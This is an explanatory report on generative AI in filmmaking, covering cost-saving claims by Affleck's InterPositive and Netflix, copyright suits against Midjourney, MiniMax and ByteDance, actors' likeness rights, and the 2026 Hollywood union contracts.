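The marketing budget is not public. Angel Studios spent $16.7 million promoting its cinema releases in the third quarter of 2025, which may have covered several films. If it spent $15 million on *Young Washington* and received half the ticket money, the film needed to gross $70 million to cover its production and marketing. Half of the $47.1 million gross is about $23.6 million, which leaves only $3.6 million for marketing after the production budget. The film may still make money from streaming, television and home video. Angel also passes part of its net revenue to film-makers, so its financial results could differ considerably from the producers'.

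The gross is also an imperfect guide to how many people saw the film. TheWrap's *‘Young Washington’ Review* objected that Angel encourages customers to buy extra tickets for other people, who may never use them. Unused tickets still count toward the gross, so they can make a film look more popular than it is.

Even a clear profit would be weak evidence for the hybrid method, since more than 90% of the shots probably involved no AI and the film opened on the eve of the country's 250th anniversary, which may have helped ticket sales. Erwin's planned sequel, *1776*, may be a better test if he films its battles on the company's new stage in Manhattan Beach. Films by other studios would also be useful evidence, but Innovative Dreams named no outside customers when it opened.

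## Time and money saved: forecasts and reported results

It is hard to tell from a film's gross how much its AI tools saved, and producers rarely publish the budgets that would show it. The most detailed public figures come from a forecast in a patent application that Ben Affleck filed in 2024, well before Netflix bought InterPositive. Netflix has since reported large savings on a few finished scenes but has not given a dollar figure for any of them.

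### The forecast in the patent application

Deadline, a Hollywood trade publication, reported on the application on 1 April 2026, less than a month after the sale. Ground News' *Before Netflix Deal, Ben Affleck's AI Firm Set Aggressive Production Cost-Cutting Targets* (2026) carries Deadline's summary, which notes that Affleck and Netflix had emphasised the benefits to the creative community when they announced the purchase. According to Moneywise's *Ben Affleck says the AI company he just sold to Netflix*, Affleck expected costs to fall by about 50% for visual effects, 70% for background actors and stand-ins, 40% for set dressing, 30% for the art department and 40% for additional production units working away from the main location. Beverly Boy also lists a 20% cut in the shooting schedule, which would shorten a 40-day shoot to 32 days.

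Jason Fisher, a former head of production at Disney+, has described how such cuts might work. Actors would perform on a stripped-down "gray stage", and AI would add the backgrounds, extras and lighting in post-production. For a scene set on a pier, the producers would save the cost of dog walkers, lamp posts and perhaps the pier itself.

Affleck applied his forecast to a hypothetical below-the-line budget of $32.1 million and took $7 million off it:

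7 ÷ 32.1 = 0.218, or about 22%

The application also forecasts below-the-line savings "conservatively reaching at least 10% to 20%", or $3.2 million to $6.4 million on the same budget. The savings in the worked example exceed the top of that range by about $600,000. The wording probably explains most of the gap, since "conservatively" and "at least" make the range a cautious minimum. Affleck also had an incentive to pick a production that suited his tool.

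Beverly Boy applies the 10% to 20% to total production costs, including the writers, directors and stars, which allows another explanation. If those people cost $15 million, the whole film would cost $47.1 million, and a $7 million saving would be 15% of that. Moneywise's version is more likely to be right because it is closer to the wording that Deadline quoted.

The mix of costs matters more than either reading, because a production's total saving is the sum of each department's cost multiplied by its percentage cut. Moneywise does not reproduce the itemised budget, but applying Affleck's percentages to the invented one below gives the same $7 million.

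| Department | Invented cost | Forecast cut | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual effects | $8 million | 50% | $4 million |
| Additional units | $2.75 million | 40% | $1.1 million |
| Background actors and stand-ins | $1 million | 70% | $0.7 million |
| Set dressing | $1.5 million | 40% | $0.6 million |
| Art department | $2 million | 30% | $0.6 million |
| Everything else | $16.85 million | 0% | $0 |
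| Total | $32.1 million | 22% | $7 million |

More than half the saving in this example comes from visual effects. If the film needed only $2 million of effects and spent the other $6 million on costs AI doesn't reduce, the total saving would drop to $4 million, or 12.5%. A courtroom drama and a space war film with the same budget could therefore fall at opposite ends of Affleck's range.

Adding the cuts together is also a problem, because a production that hires fewer extras and builds smaller sets needs more visual effects work to supply the missing people and walls with software. If the amount of effects work rises by half and AI halves the cost of each piece, the effects bill falls by only 25%, because one and a half times the work at half the price costs 75% of the original. With that much extra work, AI would have to make each piece two-thirds cheaper to cut the bill by 50%. Affleck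 may have allowed for this, but neither Moneywise nor Beverly Boy mentions it.

Affleck's percentages are best treated as sales targets from someone who knows film budgets well. Patent examiners check that an invention is new, but they don't check that a sample budget is realistic. The application also reads partly as a business plan. According to The A.V. Club, Affleck proposed recruiting "ambassadors" to make directors more comfortable with AI.

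### How many productions would repay the price

At $7 million a production, Netflix would recover the $587 million it paid for InterPositive after

587 ÷ 7 = 83.9

or about 84 productions. That sounds manageable for a company of Netflix's size, but few of its titles are likely to have $32 million of below-the-line costs, since its output includes documentaries and cheaper local series. If the average saving were $1 million, repaying the price would take 587 productions.

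The calculation also leaves out the cost of running the tool. Netflix has to pay InterPositive's staff, finish a product that wasn't ready in March, train a separate model for each production, and have people check the output. Some of these costs were already in Netflix's forecasts by the spring. In S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Netflix, Inc. FQ1 2026 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026), finance chief Spencer Neumann said that InterPositive accounted for part of $275 million in acquisition-related costs expected in 2026, and that it would also add to operating expenses. At Affleck's rate of saving, Netflix would need seven more productions to recover every extra $50 million in costs.

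The 84-production figure compares owning InterPositive with having no similar tool, but Netflix could instead have been a customer. According to Affleck's application, AI providers would charge customers "a fraction of the cost savings as their fee". Moneywise reported no percentage, but at 20%, for example, a producer who saved $7 million would pay InterPositive $1.4 million and keep $5.6 million. As a customer, Netflix would have kept the $5.6 million anyway, so buying the company saved it only the fee, and the purchase would need about 420 productions to pay for itself. Netflix also got a tool that its competitors can't use and protection against price rises, and both could be worth a lot.

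Moneywise extrapolated much further, applying a 20% cut to Netflix's annual content spending of about $18 billion to get savings of more than $3.5 billion a year. The forecast was about crews, sets and effects, but Moneywise applied it to everything Netflix spends on content, including actors' fees and live events. Live programming alone accounts for about 5% of the budget, and a tool for relighting film scenes won't reduce the cost of a live event such as a boxing match.

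A more cautious estimate starts with Netflix's current content budget of about $20 billion. If half of that went on new films and series, and 60% of that half was below the line, AI could affect $6 billion of spending. Savings of 10% to 20% would be worth $600 million to $1.2 billion a year. Netflix has not published either share, and the estimate would rise or fall in proportion to each. Even the lower figure would repay the purchase within a year, before running costs, if Affleck's percentages held across the whole slate.

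### Three hundred titles

In its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (16 July 2026), Netflix put the number of its titles using generative AI in 2026 at roughly 300. The company claimed better results, faster and at a lower cost than traditional methods, but did not quantify the savings.

The letter named three titles with "highly complex sequences" made using these tools: *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil and the American documentary series *The American Experiment*. The tasks included enlarging crowds, creating historical battles and making establishing shots, which are wide views that show where a scene takes place. On the earnings call that day, Ted Sarandos added set references, pre-visualisation and shot planning to the list, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Netflix, Inc. FQ2 2026 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2026).

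The figure of 300 measures adoption. Netflix did not define "used", so a series whose designer generated one reference picture may count the same as one with a generated cavalry charge. It also did not say how many titles were in production, so it is unclear whether 300 is most of them or a small minority. The count includes titles that used tools from Eyeline or Netflix's animation lab, as well as those that used InterPositive's.

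| Claim | Compared with | Who supplied the figure | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 titles: lower cost, no amount | "Traditional methods" | Netflix | Not stated |
| *El Eternauta*: ten times faster | Traditional effects tools | Netflix | Not stated |
| *The American Experiment*: twice as fast, half the cost | "Previous options" | Netflix | Not stated |

If all 300 titles had saved the $7 million in Affleck's example, the total would have been $2.1 billion, more than a tenth of the year's content budget. Netflix would have had good reason to publish a figure like that. Gerut (2026) reported in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* that the company's shares fell by as much as 9% after the results that evening. The average saving per title is probably much smaller, and many of the 300 may have had no measurable saving.

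Some productions may even have spent more than they would have without AI. Netflix wrote that some would have had to leave out important shots without it, and Sarandos said this was true in many cases. Suppose the director of the pier scene wants a storm. An effects company quotes $200,000, and an AI team can do it for $100,000. AI saves $100,000 if the producer would otherwise have paid the $200,000. But if the producer would have turned down the quote and filmed the argument under a plain grey sky, using AI to add the storm raises the budget by $100,000. In either case, the producer can truthfully report that the shot cost half as much as it would have by traditional methods.

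The storm may still have been worth the money. Bela Bajaria, Netflix's content chief at the time of the purchase, told Affleck that for her it was "not really about cheaper, it's really about better". A better film at the same price is a gain, although it is harder to measure and won't show up as a saving.

### *El Eternauta* and Eyeline

The best-known early example is *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science fiction series that Netflix released in 2025. On Netflix's July 2025 earnings call, Sarandos said that the makers had used AI to finish a sequence of a building collapsing in Buenos Aires ten times faster than they could have with traditional effects tools. He said that it was the first generative AI footage to appear in the finished version of a Netflix original, and that the conventional version would have been too expensive for the series' budget.

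Eyeline, Netflix's effects company, worked on the sequence with the production's own team. Eyeline grew partly out of Scanline VFX, an effects business with German roots that Netflix agreed to buy in 2021. In 2025 Netflix brought its effects and production operations together under the Eyeline name, Gerut reported. One method from Eyeline's research group, Go-with-the-Flow, steers a video model by changing the random noise from which a clip begins. The software moves patches of noise along the path an object should take, and the object in the finished clip tends to follow that path. This gives an artist more control over how a wall falls, for example, than a written description does.

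To show a building collapsing with conventional effects, artists build a digital copy of it, break the copy into pieces and simulate how they fall. They then add dust, light the scene, render it (have computers calculate each frame) and combine it with footage of the street. A generative model can skip much of this. But if the director wants a balcony to fall half a second later, a conventional artist can adjust the simulation and keep the rest, whereas a model may produce a different building. The time saved therefore depends on how many changes the director wants, and a fair comparison would measure the time from the first request to the director's approval.

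Nobody would normally make the same collapse twice, so the conventional time was presumably an estimate. Eyeline's artists know conventional effects, so it would be well placed to make one, but it belongs to the company that was promoting the result. The improvement could be tenfold if the estimate was for an elaborate simulation, but not if it was for a cheaper method, such as a miniature or a few seconds of smoke.

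Sarandos had made a looser comparison that April, saying that the whole budget of *Pedro Páramo*, a Mexican film that used AI to make actors look younger, was about the same as the effects budget of *The Irishman*, which had used older technology for the same purpose. The two films were five years apart and differed in scale and ambition, which must explain some of the difference in cost. We can't tell from his figures how much was due to AI.

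A tenfold gain on one sequence also does much less for a whole production. If a task takes up a share f of the schedule and becomes k times faster, the schedule as a whole becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

times faster. Suppose post-production lasts 40 weeks and the collapse takes up ten of them, so f is 0.25 and k is 10. The ten weeks shrink to one, the 40 weeks shrink to 31, and post-production is 1.29 times faster. Even this assumes that everyone else was waiting for the building to fall. Editors and sound mixers usually work on other scenes in the meantime, in which case the release date may not move at all.

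Netflix has described other Eyeline work without reporting savings. In its letter for the third quarter of 2025, it wrote that the makers of *Happy Gilmore 2* made characters look younger in the opening flashback by combining generative AI with Eyeline's volumetric capture, which films a person from many angles to make a moving three-dimensional copy.

### *The American Experiment*

The clearest claim about money concerns *The American Experiment*, a five-part documentary series about the United States. It contains 17 minutes of what Sarandos called AI-enhanced footage, which he said was made "twice as fast and at half the cost of previous options".

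Sarandos did not say what the previous options were. A documentary-maker can show a battle by filming re-enactors, commissioning a conventional digital army, or panning across a painting. These options differ greatly in cost, and a digital army at half the price would still be far more expensive than the painting. He also told investors that the footage had expanded the series in ways that "just wouldn't have been feasible before". If so, the conventional version would not have been made, and the 17 minutes were probably an addition to the budget, like the storm on the pier.

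"Twice as fast" is also ambiguous. Sarandos may have meant that the footage took half the working hours, or only that it was ready sooner. If four artists finish in five weeks what would take two artists ten, the work is done in half the time but still takes 20 weeks of labour.

The saving for the whole series depends on how much the 17 minutes would have cost by conventional methods. If the five episodes run for 50 minutes each, the AI footage makes up 6.8% of the 250 minutes. If those minutes would have cost the same as the rest, halving their cost would have saved 3.4% of the budget. Battles usually cost more than interviews, though. If each of the 17 minutes would have cost five times as much as an ordinary one, the saving would have been 13.4%. That is within the 10% to 20% range in Affleck's application, but the assumptions were chosen to produce that result.

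Counting failed attempts could also change the reported savings. Jon Erwin's team made 18 versions of the Red Sea for *Moses*, which took an average of about three minutes each. A producer who counted only the chosen version could report three minutes instead of nearly an hour. Discarded versions matter more when the director wants many small changes, or when a team spends two weeks on an AI shot, gives up and sends it to conventional artists. A company that reports only its finished AI scenes would leave out those two weeks.

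### The lack of independent measurement

These figures come from Affleck, who was selling a tool, and from Netflix, which has bought one and has to justify the price to its shareholders, so none of them is an independent measurement. They may still be accurate. Generating a crowd is plainly cheaper than hiring extras, and it is quite believable that AI halved the cost of some battle scenes. But Netflix chose which scenes to mention from roughly 300 titles.

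People can also honestly misjudge how much time they save. In early 2025 the research group METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who did some of their tasks with AI tools and some without. Afterwards they thought that AI had made them about 20% faster, but the recorded times showed that they had been 19% slower. The trial is a good reason to prefer recorded hours to impressions, though it doesn't show that AI slows effects artists down, because AI tools have improved a lot since then and programming is a different job from compositing.

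Netflix's accounts don't show whether AI has saved it money. Its content spending rose from $16.2 billion in 2024 to $17.1 billion in 2025, Gerut reported, and in October *Netflix content shake-up and Q3 2026 results* (Stout, 2026) still put the annual budget at about $20 billion. Total spending can rise even as individual scenes get cheaper, especially since Sarandos expects Netflix to put most of the savings into more programmes. Netflix expects its operating margin to grow from 29.5% to 31.5% in 2026, but its July forecast also included higher prices and roughly doubled advertising revenue.

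Netflix owns an effects house, Eyeline, so it could test how much time and money AI saves without much difficulty. Effects companies routinely estimate how many working days a shot will need. Eyeline could estimate 100 shots before work began, randomly assign half to AI and half to conventional artists, and record every hour, including those spent on failed shots. Directors could then judge the results without knowing which method had produced them. If Netflix published the hours and costs for both groups, other studios would have a better basis for comparing their own bills than "previous options".

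## Copyright and likeness

A shot made more cheaply with AI is worth less to a studio if the AI tool infringed someone's copyright, if an actor can sue over the shot, or if competitors can copy it freely. American courts have not settled whether an AI company may train on films without permission. Actors' control over digital copies of their faces depends on their contracts and on which state's law applies. The rules on copyright in AI-made footage are clearer, but they can leave parts of a film unprotected.

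### Training and fair use

The owner of a film's copyright has the exclusive right to copy the film. Training a model on a film involves copying it, because engineers first have to store the film and cut it into clips. An AI company without a licence therefore usually relies on fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. No single factor decides the case, so a company can copy whole films and still win.

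The AI companies' best precedent concerns books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train its model on books it had legally bought (Wallis, 2025), but he did not excuse the pirated copies it had also collected. Films are harder to acquire legally for training. Anyone can scan a paper book, but most discs and streams are encrypted, and breaking the encryption can violate a separate law even if the training itself would be fair use.

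The US Copyright Office, which registers works and advises Congress, took a stricter view in *Generative AI Training*, a pre-publication report from May 2025. It expected some training to be fair use and some not. It said a company goes beyond the established limits of fair use if it uses huge collections of works commercially to produce material that competes with them, especially if it obtained the works illegally. Courts don't have to follow the Office, but its reasoning favors the studios because a generated picture of Darth Vader competes with Disney's own pictures of him.

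### The Midjourney case

Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. sued in September. The court merged the cases that November, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*. Disney and Universal's *Midjourney Lawsuit* (2025) alleges both direct infringement, meaning that Midjourney did the copying itself, and secondary infringement, which would make it responsible for what its subscribers copied. The studios argue that Midjourney could have kept their films out of the training data and controlled what subscribers asked for, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

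Most earlier suits against AI developers were about training. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) pointed out that the studios focus more on the pictures and videos that users generate. This is sensible because a jury can recognise Darth Vader without knowing how the model was trained. *AI Copyright Showdown*, by the law firm Shumaker, raises the possibility that the studios could lose over training and still win over what users generate.

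Midjourney argues that its model learns in much the way "humans learn to draw or paint", according to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps* (2025). It also argues that the model stores statistical relationships instead of copies, and that users are responsible for any infringement. The comparison with human learning is a better defence of training than of the pictures the model produces, since a person can study Darth Vader but would usually need Disney's permission to sell paintings of him.

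The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Midjourney also complains that the studios never used its procedure for removing infringing material. Such procedures can protect a website from liability for what its users upload. They are poorly suited to an image generator, because Midjourney's software makes the picture from the user's prompt.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court made one part of the studios' case against Midjourney harder with its ruling in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, which concerned an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. *New York Times’ contributory infringement claims fails under Supreme Court’s standard* (2026), from the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, explains that a company is now liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it acted intentionally, for example by encouraging infringement or designing its service for it. In July,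 Midjourney asked the court hearing its case to reject the studios' contributory claim on this basis. The studios replied that Midjourney had misread the decision and that it still allows claims over the intentional promotion of infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

If Midjourney won this motion, it would still face the claims that Midjourney itself copied the studios' films and produced infringing pictures. Those claims are the larger part of the case.

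The studios have meanwhile won access to the training data. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) describes an order of 29 September covering the video model and versions 4 to 8 of the image model. Midjourney must copy the complete datasets, including captions, into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers and experts control. A named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. The copies must include any embedding vectors Midjourney kept. These numerical summaries let software search for similar pictures, so an expert could look for Darth Vader without viewing every image. The data should show which of the studios' works Midjourney used, and may show where it got them, but a judge or jury must still decide whether the use was fair.

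The case was still open in mid-October, and the court had not ruled on fair use. PayAuthors reported that the motion based on *Cox* was still pending. According to the law firm McKool Smith, the court had given the parties until 19 August to try private mediation and until 9 November to exchange expert evidence. The September order suggests that they did not settle.

### MiniMax and the problem of distance

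In September 2025 the same three studios sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. MiniMax had marketed Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and used the studios' characters in its advertisements. It also sponsored tutorials on making clips such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park", according to the law firm Offit Kurman.

Specialists told the studios that formally serving the lawsuit in China and Singapore could take eight to 24 months. In December the judge threatened to dismiss the case because 90 days had passed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*.

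AI Law Wiki's *Disney v MiniMax Motions Dismiss 2026* describes the defendants' arguments after they appeared in the case. They contended that the training took place in China, beyond the reach of American copyright law. They also argued that the 52 sample videos in the complaint were generated by the studios' own side, and that an owner can't infringe its own copyright. But the samples also show what Hailuo would make for an ordinary customer.

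Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. rejected the motions to dismiss on 22 May 2026. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney, Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), he found that an application to register the MiniMax trademark in the United States was enough, for now, to give an American court authority over the defendants. He also found that distinctive characters have copyright protection separate from the films they appear in. He considered it plausible, based on the samples, that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted" and, based on the advertisements, that MiniMax had encouraged infringement.

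At this stage a judge asks only whether the studios would have a case if their allegations were true. Blumenfeld has not found MiniMax liable, and the company can presumably return to the question of where it trained the model once there is evidence about its computers.

This contributory claim survived because of the advertisements, while others have failed since *Cox*. In New York, Judge Stein refused to let two newspapers add new contributory claims against Microsoft, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported in *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). Midjourney's motion may therefore depend on how the company promoted its service.

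### The agreement with ByteDance

The studios chose to negotiate with another Chinese company, ByteDance, which owns TikTok. ByteDance released its video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. A realistic video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt soon went viral, and its maker wrote that it had taken a two-line prompt, according to PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026). Other clips used Marvel and *Star Wars* characters.

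Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount, Netflix and Sony each sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. Disney called ByteDance's conduct a "virtual smash-and-grab", according to a *Los Angeles Times* report carried by ArcaMax. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association (MPA) also sent a cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI company. ByteDance had already promised better safeguards, but the MPA wanted "far more than general statements" and a written list of specific steps within a week, as Axios reported in *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). In March two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch, called on ByteDance to shut down Seedance 2.0.

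On 17 August the MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding. It covers Seedance and the image generator Seedream, as offered through TikTok, its American joint venture, the video editor CapCut and the app Dreamina. In the announcement, reproduced in Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), the parties commit to "maintain strong guardrails" and to keep working together as the technology changes. The MPA also credited ByteDance with better protection in its latest models, Seedance 2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro.

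The public terms require little else of ByteDance. Knapp (2026) noted in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* that the two sides had not readily shared specific details. The announcement sets no deadline, penalty or acceptable rate of failure. The private text may be stricter, but outsiders can't check whether ByteDance complies with it.

Companies usually build such guardrails at two points. Software can refuse a request that names Iron Man, and it can compare the finished video with pictures of protected characters before the user sees it. A user can get around the first check by asking for a man in a red and gold flying suit. The second check is harder to evade, but it may also block a home video of a child in a costume. If users asked for protected characters a million times a day, filters that caught 99.9% of the attempts would still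 let through a thousand videos daily.

The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood's MPA* called the agreement "a truce, not a settlement". The agreement addresses the videos people make much more than the films ByteDance may have trained on. The announcement mentions no payment to the studios and doesn't waive their claims over past training. It is also unclear how far the agreement protects actors, because the MPA's members don't own Tom Cruise's likeness, even if they own many of his films.

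The agreement still gave the studios terms they could not have won quickly in court. ByteDance agreed within six months of the MPA's letter, whereas the MiniMax case, after eight months, had only recently survived a motion to dismiss.

### Why studios sue some companies and work with others

David Singer, the studios' lead lawyer in the Midjourney case, has argued that the studios want Midjourney to stop copying their films and series, but don't want to close it or stop AI, according to *Midjourney*, an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA (Сизов, 2026). This fits Disney's behaviour, since Disney could limit what OpenAI did with its characters but had no say in what Midjourney did with them.

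A licence settles matters with only one company. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* observes that Disney would have remained exposed on every other AI platform. Studios put pressure on the other companies by suing them. The maximum statutory damages are $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, or $15 million for a hundred works, which a large AI company could afford. A court order to retrain or withdraw a model would be a much greater threat, and would give a company a strong reason to negotiate.

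Licences may also help the studios in court, because fair use depends partly on harm to the market for the original work. If AI companies pay for films, a company that uses them without paying deprives the owner of a fee. The Copyright Office accepted this argument where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop, but Alsup rejected it in the Anthropic case. Disney's agreement with OpenAI and Google's talks with the studios show demand for characters, but they don't establish a price for training on films.

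Midjourney has tried to use the studios' interest in AI against them, arguing that they "cannot have it both ways" and that dozens of its subscribers have Disney or Universal email addresses. To support this, it demanded records of the studios' work with AI and the prompts they had typed into Midjourney. On 15 June 2026 the magistrate judge refused to make the studios disclose prompts that had not produced material in the complaint, as Tushnet (2026) reports in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*. The studios do have to provide information about AI use that led to pictures or videos for consumers.

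Midjourney then asked the court to remove that limit. It argued that if the studios train models for internal storyboards, this could show that the whole industry trains on unlicensed material. Such evidence would help Midjourney if a studio had trained on other people's films, but much less if the studio had used its own library or an employee had only typed a request into Midjourney.

### Keanu Reeves's face

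Lionsgate's 2024 deal with Runway led TheWrap to question whether the studio, which owns the *John Wick* films, could use Keanu Reeves's face to train an AI model without asking him. Ray Seilie, an entertainment lawyer, told TheWrap that various people hold rights in every production, and that the matter "gets very thorny" once software can show an actor saying something he never said.

Copyright gives Reeves little help. In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected an actress's claim to a separate copyright in her performance in a film. If performers held such copyrights, everyone who appeared in a film might be able to block its release.

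Reeves can rely more on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. It comes from state law and varies by state. A dispute over the series *Cheers* shows how it can limit a studio. A company had opened airport bars modelled on the one in the series, with robots resembling two of the regular customers. Paramount owned the characters and had licensed the company to use them, but the actors, George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, sued. In 1997 a federal appeals court let their case continue, reasoning that actors do not give up control of their own likeness by playing a fictional character.

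An AI-made John Wick who looks like Reeves raises much the same problem. Lionsgate could respond that free speech law strongly protects films. In 2018 a California appeals court relied on that protection when it rejected Olivia de Havilland's suit over a series that portrayed her without her permission. But a human actress played de Havilland in that series, and the argument seems weaker if a digital Reeves does a job that the real Reeves would otherwise have done.

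Reeves's rights are less certain if a studio trains a model on his films but doesn't generate his likeness. Publicity laws mostly deal with displaying or selling a likeness. If Lionsgate trained a model on *John Wick* and used it only to design nightclubs, Reeves might have no claim under those laws, even though the model had learned from his face. He would have a much stronger claim if Lionsgate used the same model to generate a new fight scene with him in it.

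The actor's contract may settle the matter without a court ruling. Lionsgate released the first film in 2014, well before generative video was practical. Film contracts commonly give a studio broad rights to edit and reuse a performance, often including in media not yet invented. A studio could claim that these rights cover an AI remake. The actor's lawyer would reply that they don't allow the studio to generate a new performance.

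Keanu Reeves may be better protected than most actors. He told *Wired* in 2023 that his contracts bar studios from digitally changing his performances, though he doesn't mind an editor removing a blink. Years earlier, film-makers had added a tear to his face. Michael Burns said he could have a *John Wick* anime within three hours, and he expected to make a payment for it. If Reeves's *John Wick* contracts contain that clause, the anime would probably also need his consent.

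California has passed a law that reaches some old contracts. It applies to new performances by a digital replica from 1 January 2025, even if the actor signed earlier. It makes a clause unenforceable when three conditions are all met:

- The clause lets a company use a replica in place of work the actor would have done in person.
- It doesn't describe the intended uses in reasonable detail.
- The actor had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union contract that covers replicas.

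A vague clause from 2014 would probably meet the first two conditions. But Reeves works under a union contract that covers replicas, so the clause could still be enforceable, and his protection would depend on the union's rules on consent and pay. The law gives more protection to an extra who has no union or lawyer.

Another California law requires permission from a dead performer's estate for many uses of a replica. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects voices as well as faces, and allows suits against suppliers of software made mainly for unauthorised copying. The federal NO FAKES Act, which senators introduced in 2024, would create a national right over digital replicas. A studio that distributes a film nationally therefore has to consider several sets of rules. Seilie thought cautious studio lawyers were "seeking permission rather than forgiveness".

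### Who owns AI-made footage

American copyright protects only what a human created. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture whose owner had named a machine as its sole author. *Copyrightability*, a report the Copyright Office published that January, explains how the Office applies the rule to generative AI. The Office looks for human expression in the finished work. That expression may come from a person's own drawing or footage, creative changes to the AI's output, or the way a person selects and arranges the pieces.

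Writing a prompt is not enough to copyright the output, at least with current tools. The U.S. Copyright Office reasoned that a prompt conveys an idea but leaves the model to determine how to express it, and that the same prompt can produce many different results. Repeated prompting doesn't change this. Jason Allen used at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning picture with Midjourney, and the Office still refused to register it in 2023 because he would not exclude the AI-made parts from his claim.

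The consequences for a film depend on how much of it a crew made.

| Footage | What people contributed | What copyright probably protects |
|---|---|---|
| The sisters on the pier, with a stunt wire removed | Performances, camerawork, lighting and editing | The shot |
| The sisters in front of a generated sea | The same, plus a prompt for the sea | The combined shot, but not the sea alone |
| An anime *John Wick* from one prompt | The original film and one sentence | Whatever comes from the original, but little that is new |

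The retouched shot is the easiest case because people planned and filmed the footage and AI made only a small repair. The Copyright Office doesn't treat that kind of help as a threat to copyright.

The Office's report gives an example similar to the generated sea: a film with AI-made effects or backgrounds has copyright protection as a whole, even if those elements would have none separately. A competitor couldn't copy the scene with the sisters in it, but could probably copy the empty sea. Jon Erwin picked from 18 versions of the Red Sea for *Moses*, but that would not help much, because in the Office's view choosing one AI output doesn't make a person its author. An artist who first painted the waves would have a better claim, as long as the painting was still recognisable in the result.

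Burns's anime is the hardest case. Jacob Noti-Victor, a professor at Cardozo Law School, told TheWrap that a film made by "just putting in a prompt" would have a "Swiss cheese copyright". Lionsgate would still own the character, the plot and any dialogue carried over from the original, so nobody else could legally sell copies of the whole anime. Copyright would not cover the parts the model added, such as a redesigned city or a new villain. If editors rearranged the scenes and artists redrew the villain, their changes would extend copyright to some of those parts.

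In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture made almost entirely of AI-generated pieces. Its maker had chosen areas of an image and had software regenerate them about 35 times. The registration covers the selection and arrangement of the pieces, not each piece separately. A film editor makes thousands of such choices, so a film built from generated clips could also have some protection if a person assembled it with care.

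Studios have practical reasons to record what people and AI each contributed to a film. Anyone registering copyright in a film must disclose AI-made material that is more than trivial, and an inaccurate application can weaken the registration in a later lawsuit. Dated sketches and earlier versions of a shot would help prove a person's contribution.

The gaps could matter most for characters, which studios also sell as toys, games and theme-park rides. If the director of the pier film added a sea monster using an unaltered AI-generated design, and the monster became a hit, a toy company that copied the design might not infringe any copyright. It could face a trademark claim if it used the film's title. Paying an artist to design the monster first would cost little compared with the sales the studio could lose.

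## What the union contracts allow

Few actors can negotiate a personal ban on digital changes, as Keanu Reeves says he has. Most rely on the contract between their union and the studios, which sets minimum terms for everyone it covers. Writers, actors and directors each ratified a new four-year contract in 2026. The actors' contract has detailed rules on copying a performer, but none of the three requires a studio to ask permission before it trains its own model on footage it owns.

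### Who bargains with whom

The AMPTP bargains for the studios and streaming services with one union at a time. The Directors Guild of America (DGA) represents directors as well as the assistant directors and unit production managers who run the schedule and the budget. Most of the crew belong to IATSE, the stage and film technicians' union, which includes the Animation Guild. Drivers and location managers belong to the Teamsters.

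| Union | Main workers covered | Contract runs until | Vote in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | Screenwriters | 1 May 2030 | 90.4% |
| SAG-AFTRA | Actors, stunt performers, background actors | 30 June 2030 | 91.42% |
| DGA | Directors, assistant directors, unit production managers | 30 June 2030 | "Overwhelming", no figure given |
| IATSE | Camera, lighting, editing, sets and other crew | 31 July 2027 | 85.9% |
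| Animation Guild | Animation artists and writers | 31 July 2027 | 76.1% |

The writers cast 4,738 votes, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026). SAG-AFTRA reached its agreement on 2 May, and members ratified it in June. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reported that only 19.25% of members returned a ballot, so fewer than 18% of eligible members voted yes. Nolan and Hollander announced the directors' result on 26 June in *DGA Membership Ratifies New Contract by Overwhelming Margin* (2026).

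### Scripts and chatbots

The main AI rules for writers are in their 2023 contract and were meant to address the fear that a studio would hire a writer cheaply to fix a chatbot's draft. Under the contract, AI can't be a writer, and its output doesn't count as literary or source material.

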